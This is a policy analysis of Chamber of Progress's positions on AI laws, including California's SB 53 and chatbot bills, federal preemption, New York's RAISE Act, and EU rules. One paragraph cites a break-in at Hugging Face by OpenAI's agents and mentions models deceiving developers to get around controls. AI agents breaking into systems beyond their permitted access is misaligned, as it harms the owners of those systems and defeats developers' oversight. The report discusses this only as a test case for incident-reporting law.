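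Legislators narrowed the bill again in early September, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing a requirement for outside audits that would have begun in 2030. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that Chamber of Progress still asked Newsom to veto it. The group called the bill's terms "sweeping restrictions" that would chill entrepreneurship. Winsome Marketing's blog quotes Singleton as saying that SB 53 "could send a chilling signal to the next generation of entrepreneurs".

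The final text gives little support to that prediction. Most new companies will never train a model with 10^26 operations. A company that did, but had revenue below $500 million, would have to publish basic facts about its model, report incidents and respect whistleblower protections. It would not face the $1 million penalty, which applies only to large developers. That penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, although penalties for several violations could add up. The law also never forbids a company to release a model, so "restrictions" is an odd word for what it requires.

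The companies that SB 53 regulates were less critical of it than Chamber of Progress was. Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. Without the law, it argued, competition might tempt companies to disclose less. Meta, one of Chamber of Progress's corporate partners, called the law "a positive step". Public statements don't show whether Chamber of Progress reached its position independently, as it says it does, or whether Meta found it convenient to sound agreeable while its trade association objected.

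CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet gained a good deal from their more flexible position. In July they asked for protection for honest mistakes in public statements and for fewer overlapping definitions, and the September text included both. They also objected to counting contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules, though they suggested a new term that would still cover them. Legislators went further and removed contractors altogether, which left outside testers and auditors without the law's protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The three groups did not get the 60 days they wanted to correct a violation, and CCIA eventually called for a veto too. Chamber of Progress benefited from some of the same amendments, but its own main proposal, a capability-based threshold, survived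 only as something the state's Department of Technology may recommend from 2027.

### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the state has not yet published any figures on how it is working. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first anonymised summary of incidents by January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must send one on whistleblower reports by the same date.

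The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much the amendments to SB 53's incident-reporting rule matter. The July 2025 text covered any loss of control of a model that damaged someone's property. The final law covers loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the break-in hurt nobody and did not demonstrate such a risk. If it did file a report, the public could not see it, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

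The July letter predicted that uncertainty "could push critical AI development efforts out of state or abroad". OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, continued to develop frontier models through 2026, so the prediction has not come true for them. That is weak evidence about the law's effect, because companies that already published safety frameworks had little new to do. Singleton's prediction about entrepreneurs is harder to check, because no one can count the companies that were never founded. Comparisons between states are also unreliable, because so few companies anywhere train models above the threshold that one or two relocations could reverse the result.

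### Companion chatbots

California's other large AI dispute of 2025 concerned companion chatbots, which users treat as friends or partners. Families had sued over chatbots that they said had helped young people take their own lives. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. State Senator Steve Padilla's less restrictive SB 243 required companies to disclose that the chatbot was a machine wherever someone might be misled, to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and to take reasonable measures against sexual content for minors.

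Chief executive Adam Kovacevich spoke for Chamber of Progress on AB 1064 and SB 243. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, quotes him arguing that AB 1064 defined a companion so broadly that "you'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool that doesn't fit", and that this would discourage educational products. Kovacevich called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable". The organisation reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2025, on these and many other bills.

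The wording of AB 1064 was a problem because a general-purpose chatbot can produce almost any kind of text if a user tries hard enough, so a company could seldom show that harmful conduct was not foreseeable. The safe course would have been to shut children out. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Newsom gave this reason when he vetoed the bill in October, warning that it might amount to a total ban for minors. Lawmakers might have met the objection without abandoning the bill by using a standard of reasonable care.

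Newsom signed SB 243 after several of its early supporters had withdrawn their support. Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew after amendments removed outside audits, and the Tech Oversight Project also objected to new exemptions for video games and smart speakers. The legislature returned to the subject the next year, and by mid-September 2026 Newsom had signed several more bills on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

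| Bill | Speaker | Position | Reason | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2355 (2024), AI in political advertisements | Singleton | Support | Informs voters while allowing campaigns to use AI | Signed |
| SB 53 (2025), frontier models | Singleton, and a letter printed without a signer | Oppose | Vague risks, paperwork, harm to new companies | Signed |
| AB 1064 (2025), chatbots for children | Kovacevich | Oppose | Definition would cover educational tools | Vetoed |
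| SB 243 (2025), chatbots for all users | Kovacevich | Came to support | Targeted and workable | Signed |

### Does the record fit a principle of specific harms?

O'Boyle asked legislators in 2024 to regulate harmful uses of AI, and the 2025 letter criticized spending effort on hypothetical risks instead of "actual, demonstrable harms". Support for AB 2355 and SB 243 fits that principle well because each bill addresses an identifiable use and a harm that people had already reported or could easily foresee. Most of the case against SB 53 also fits it, if one accepts that catastrophic risks from AI are hypothetical.

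The incident reports are an exception, because an organisation that wants evidence of harm before regulation has a reason to welcome a rule for collecting it, particularly after legislators limited most of the reports to cases in which someone was hurt. Chamber of Progress could have supported that part of SB 53 and opposed the rest. It could also have credited the bill for CalCompute, which its letter did not mention.

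The organisation's opposition to AB 1064 is hard to reconcile with the principle, because the bill concerned a particular product, a particular group of users and harms that families were already describing in court. Kovacevich had good grounds for objecting to the bill's breadth, but a drafting problem does not make the harm speculative. The organisation's 2022 opposition to AB 2408, the bill on social media addiction, is even harder to reconcile with the principle, because the June version required families to prove actual harm.

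Cost to technology companies explains these positions better. AB 2355 put its duty on political campaigns, while AB 1064, AB 2408 and SB 53 put theirs on the companies. Support for SB 243 is the one position in the table that counts against this explanation, because the bill gave chatbot companies new duties and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups, warned that it would invite speculative lawsuits. But Chamber of Progress came to support SB 243 when the stricter AB 1064 was also moving through the legislature, so a group concerned only with its partners' costs might have done the same.

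## Federal policy, other states and other countries, 2024 to 2026

While Todd O'Boyle campaigned against SB 1047 in Sacramento, Chamber of Progress made two filings with federal agencies on how government should treat AI models.

### The federal filings of 2024

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on internet policy, asked for comments on the risks and benefits of open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Chamber of Progress replied on March 27 with a comment headed "Allow for Both Open and Closed AI Models", listed without a signer. O'Boyle argued for the same policy on July 12 in a comment to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which had held a workshop on competition in AI.

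In that comment, signed by O'Boyle, Chamber of Progress (2024) called for an "abundance" of open and closed models. O'Boyle reasoned that models of different sizes and designs suit different jobs, and that start-ups save time and money by building on someone else's model. More models should therefore mean more competition, O'Boyle argued. The argument is sensible, although O'Boyle's source for the value of open models was an explanatory page by Amazon, one of the organisation's funders.

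O'Boyle then cited Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, who had told the workshop that much of the harmful content AI can generate is already on the internet. On this argument, regulators should consider only the marginal risk, meaning the danger a new model adds beyond what people can already do.

This test is hard to apply to open models, mainly because nobody can recall them. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can fix it or cut off access. Once it has published the weights, other people keep their copies and can train the safeguards out. An estimate of marginal risk would therefore have to hold for every later use of the model, including uses with tools that don't exist yet. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, also pointed out that open weights bring only some of the benefits of open-source software. But permanence is a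 better argument for testing a model before release than for banning open models, and it is a weaker argument once an equally capable model is freely available. That July, NTIA took a position close to O'Boyle's, recommending that the government monitor the risks and not restrict open weights for the time being.

Allowing both open-weight and closed models was also an easy position for Chamber of Progress to take, because Meta was publishing the weights of its main models while Google kept its best ones closed.

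O'Boyle's other argument was that licensing, compulsory audits and heavy fines keep small firms out of the market. The filing offered three pieces of evidence:

- **European fines.** The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But those maximums apply only to practices that the Act bans outright, and a small company faces whichever figure is lower. A start-up with €2 million in turnover would risk at most €140,000.
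- **Apple's delay.** Apple was withholding its new AI features from the EU. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and its decision reveals little about start-ups in any case.
- **Investors' fears.** A 2019 paper by Michael Masnick of the Copia Institute found that American rules friendly to online intermediaries attracted venture capital. This suggests that liability matters to investors, but the paper was about websites that host other people's content.

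None of this shows that a rule limited to the largest developers would keep small firms out. The argument holds only for the rare newcomer rich enough to cross such a rule's threshold, as does O'Boyle's claim that SB 1047 entrenched incumbents.

O'Boyle also gave competition less weight in the filing where the large companies' own conduct was at issue. O'Boyle quoted Senator Amy Klobuchar's warning about "exclusionary conduct" in the AI supply chain, and responded that the biggest bottleneck was access to computing. The filing called for faster permits for subsidised chip factories and permanent funding for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time. Both might help, but neither would stop a dominant company from shutting out a rival. O'Boyle also opposed "a presumption against mergers". The prospect of a sale attracts investors to start-ups,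 but a start-up that Google buys no longer competes with Google. At the time, the Antitrust Division was suing Google and Apple, two of the organisation's corporate partners.

### Whether Congress should override the states

In 2025 the debate in Washington moved to federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides or bars state laws on the same subject. Congress and the White House made three main proposals in just over a year.

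The House's 2025 budget bill included a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems, with some exceptions, according to the text quoted in an NAIA statement to Congress. The Senate rejected the clause 99 to 1, and Congress later dropped a similar measure from the annual defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026).

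In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Levy reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that six months later states were increasingly regulating AI, though with narrower bills than before.

The third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, came out in June 2026. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In exchange, it would put federal duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. According to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), these are a published safety framework, a safety report before each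 new frontier model, incident reports, and audits by federally licensed private bodies. The penalty would be $1 million per violation.

In a 2023 letter to the Senate, K.J. Bagchi complained that patchy state privacy rules burdened developers and left some people unprotected. Chamber of Progress (2025) announced in September 2025 that Bagchi was returning as Vice President of U.S. Policy and Government Relations. The letter predates all three proposals, so it does not commit Bagchi to any of them. Its reasoning supports a federal law that replaces state laws, but counts against the ten-year moratorium, which would have suspended state laws without replacing them with any federal protection.

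The House draft fits Bagchi's reasoning better, but it would be awkward for the organisation to support. Most of the draft's duties resemble those in SB 53, which Chamber of Progress opposed outright, and O'Boyle had warned the Justice Department against "rigorous mandatory compliance audits". NetChoice, its ally against SB 1047, has complained that the audits could expose trade secrets. Chamber of Progress also doesn't support a rule merely because it is national. In July 2025 two senators proposed to bar AI companies from training on copyrighted works, and Chamber of Progress called the bill "a direct attack on the principle of fair use".

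Preemption also complicates the organisation's appeal to Democrats. In September 2025 the group wrote that Democrats "used to be the party of innovation" and should recover their optimism about technology. Two months later the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) announced that a super-majority of its members opposed putting preemption in the defence bill. Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, said that tying broadband grants to a moratorium on state AI laws would punish communities "for insisting on reasonable safeguards". The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party, also argued against preemption.

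Not all Democrats agree. Democrat Lori Trahan wrote the House draft with Republican Jay Obernolte, and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters joined them in releasing it. According to ArcaMax, Trahan had already faced considerable pushback over preemption. *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* (MacKenzie) reports that more than 200 state lawmakers from both parties then urged Congress to reject the draft's preemption provision. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI but "net-negative as written" because of the preemption.

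The draft's effect on state laws depends largely on what counts as "targeting the development" of a model. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that requires companies to summarise their training data. The Washington Examiner reported that it would spare Illinois's SB 315, a transparency bill for the largest models, but a company could plausibly argue in court that such a law targets development. By late November 2026 Congress was considering a federal "floor", which usually means a minimum standard that states may exceed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described CCIA, not Chamber of Progress, as leading the industry's side.

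The case for preemption depends on state laws conflicting badly enough to justify overriding them. *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, offered some evidence of this. It reported that four progressive states were considering more than 240 AI bills, and that a 2024 survey of state proposals had found 57 definitions of AI or automated decision systems. But most bills never become law, so companies have fewer rules to comply with than these numbers suggest.

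### New York, Colorado and Connecticut

New York's RAISE Act, a bill on frontier models, at first differed from another state's proposal, but the resulting laws were similar. On May 12, 2025, Chamber of Progress, seven other organisations and one individual wrote to the legislature's leaders opposing the bill. The letter, published as R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), does not name any staff member. The signers warned that the bill would make New York "a de facto national regulator" and might conflict with other states' rules.

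They also said it endangered the state's more than 2,000 AI start-ups, which had raised over $17 billion. If that sum covers all of them, the average is about $8.5 million each. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that the bill passed in June applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. A few of the richest start-ups might have spent that much, but the typical one could not have.

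Some of the other objections were better. The May version tied fines to a company's computing budget and headcount, which the signers said would penalise investment in research. The bill that passed instead capped fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The signers also asked why, if models were dangerous, the bill exempted Empire AI, a computing project for the state's universities. This was a fair question, since a university could train a dangerous model too. But the signers concluded from the exemption that the whole bill was unnecessary, when it showed at most that the exemption was a mistake.

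The signers were less convincing about liability. They wrote that making developers answer for misuse was like blaming a carmaker for every accident. The bill's requirements were closer to carmakers' existing duties to test their cars and fix dangerous designs. Developers had to describe "reasonable protections" against critical harm, and could not release a model if their own tests showed that it posed an unreasonable risk. The signers also feared that the state might have to approve new models, but the release rule left that decision to the developer.

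After the bill passed, Chamber of Progress wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale" and any demonstrated urgency. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, replied that AI companies were not living up to their White House promises and had released some models without published safety information. When Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code for AI developers, Gounardes and Bores (2025) argued in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible* that companies able to follow the code could also comply with their bill. Amazon's signature is awkward for Chamber of Progress, which Amazon funds and which had called the burdens "unworkable", but it does not prove that the rules are worth their cost.

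Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with language almost word for word from California's SB 53, according to people who had seen the proposal and spoke to Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). She signed the act in December 2025. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) found only minor, though meaningful, differences between the two states' laws. The conflict that the May signers feared had mostly disappeared, at least for frontier models, without any action by Congress.

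Colorado's SB 24-205 dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about people. In May 2024 Chamber of Progress joined local businesses at a press conference to urge Governor Jared Polis to veto it. Polis signed it "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Chamber of Progress said the law threatened to undermine local AI start-ups.

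This opposition is hard to reconcile with O'Boyle's call two months earlier to regulate applications instead of models. A system that screens job applicants is an application, and Bagchi had himself raised discrimination with Congress. The organisation could still object to the law's breadth, a concern Polis partly shared. In May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that keeps disclosure requirements but omits the bias audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Polis had been asking for a revision for two years and the Justice Department had challenged part of the old law, so Chamber of Progress can claim only a small share of the credit.

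Connecticut considered a similar bill, SB 2, in 2025. It included a protection that Bagchi had asked Congress for in 2023, under which a company that reported a problem with its system and promptly fixed it would not be punished. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) records that, even with this protection, the state's own economic development commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, shared trade associations' fear that companies would leave rather than comply.

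### Europe and Canada

When EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act in May 2024, Chamber of Progress complained that it put hurdles in the way of AI development "rather than directly addressing harms". This complaint is only partly accurate. The Act does regulate developers of general-purpose models, but it also bans certain harmful practices and applies many of its strictest requirements to particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring.

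The organisation's later comments focused more on timing. In July 2025, when the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models, Chamber of Progress welcomed the effort to streamline the rules but worried that businesses had too little time to comply. That November it welcomed the digital omnibus, a European Commission package to simplify the EU's digital laws and delay parts of the AI Act.

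The Council of the EU gave the AI part of the package final approval on June 29, 2026. According to the Council's *Timeline*, rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and rules for those built into products will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The same law bans AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Chamber of Progress thus got more time for businesses and a ban on the kind of specific harm its staff say lawmakers should target.

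In October 2025 the organisation hired Josh Tabish as Senior Director for Canada, its first employee there, after expanding into the EU and the United Kingdom in 2024. Tabish had been policy director at the Canadian Internet Registration Authority, which manages the .ca domain. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had died in Parliament in January 2025, and the organisation took no position on a replacement when it announced Tabish's appointment.
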